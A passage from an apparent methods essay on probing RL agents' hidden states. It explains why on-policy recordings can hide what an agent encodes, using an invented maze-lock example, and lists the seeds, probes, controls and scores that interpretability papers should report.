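The on-policy recording can also be the misleading one. In another invented maze, a door behind the agent's starting point is locked in half of all episodes. The agent can see the lock only if it turns back, which it does in one episode in 500, but it then remembers what it saw. A set of 200 on-policy episodes has a 67% chance of containing no such episode, so a probe for the lock fails. A human player turns back often, and a probe on the replayed log is right 90% of the time.

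The on-policy result doesn't show that the agent can't encode the lock. But the log might give away whether the door is locked, for example if the player walks through the door whenever it is open. To test this, the researcher can clamp the agent to the same actions for locked and unlocked doors, making it turn back, look at the door and return to the corridor. If the probe then succeeds, the agent can encode the lock but rarely has a reason to. If it fails, the log probably gave the answer away.

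A negative result therefore applies only to the kinds of history in the recording. Lambrechts and colleagues note the same limit on their positive result, since their main experiments covered only histories from the agent's own learned behaviour.

### What a paper should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state the scope of a claim, its uncertainty, the null models they tested and the alternatives they couldn't rule out. For a replay diagnosis, other researchers would need at least the following:

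- the checkpoint and random seed of every agent, and everything each network received as input, including past actions, rewards and internal noise;
- who or what produced the stored trajectories, the step where each fragment starts, the initial hidden state and the length of any burn-in;
- the self-replay differences at every step, with the software versions and numerical precision;
- the layer, type and training procedure of every probe, including those that failed, and how the researchers divided the episodes into training and test sets;
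- the frequency of each label, and all four transfer scores for each agent, as both accuracy and AUROC;
- the margins and when the researchers chose them, the intervals over episodes and agents, and the number of features and layers they tested;
- for clamped or restored runs, the prescribed actions and the full contents of the snapshots.

The paper should also include the scores from shuffled labels and from an untrained agent. If the untrained agent scores as well as the trained one, training may not have produced the encoding. These controls can take little compute, because with only 20 random repetitions the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is below 0.05.

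Publishing the raw logs and hidden states would let others try a better probe without retraining the agents. If the verdict is "undecided", the paper should list the remaining explanations and the check that would distinguish them.
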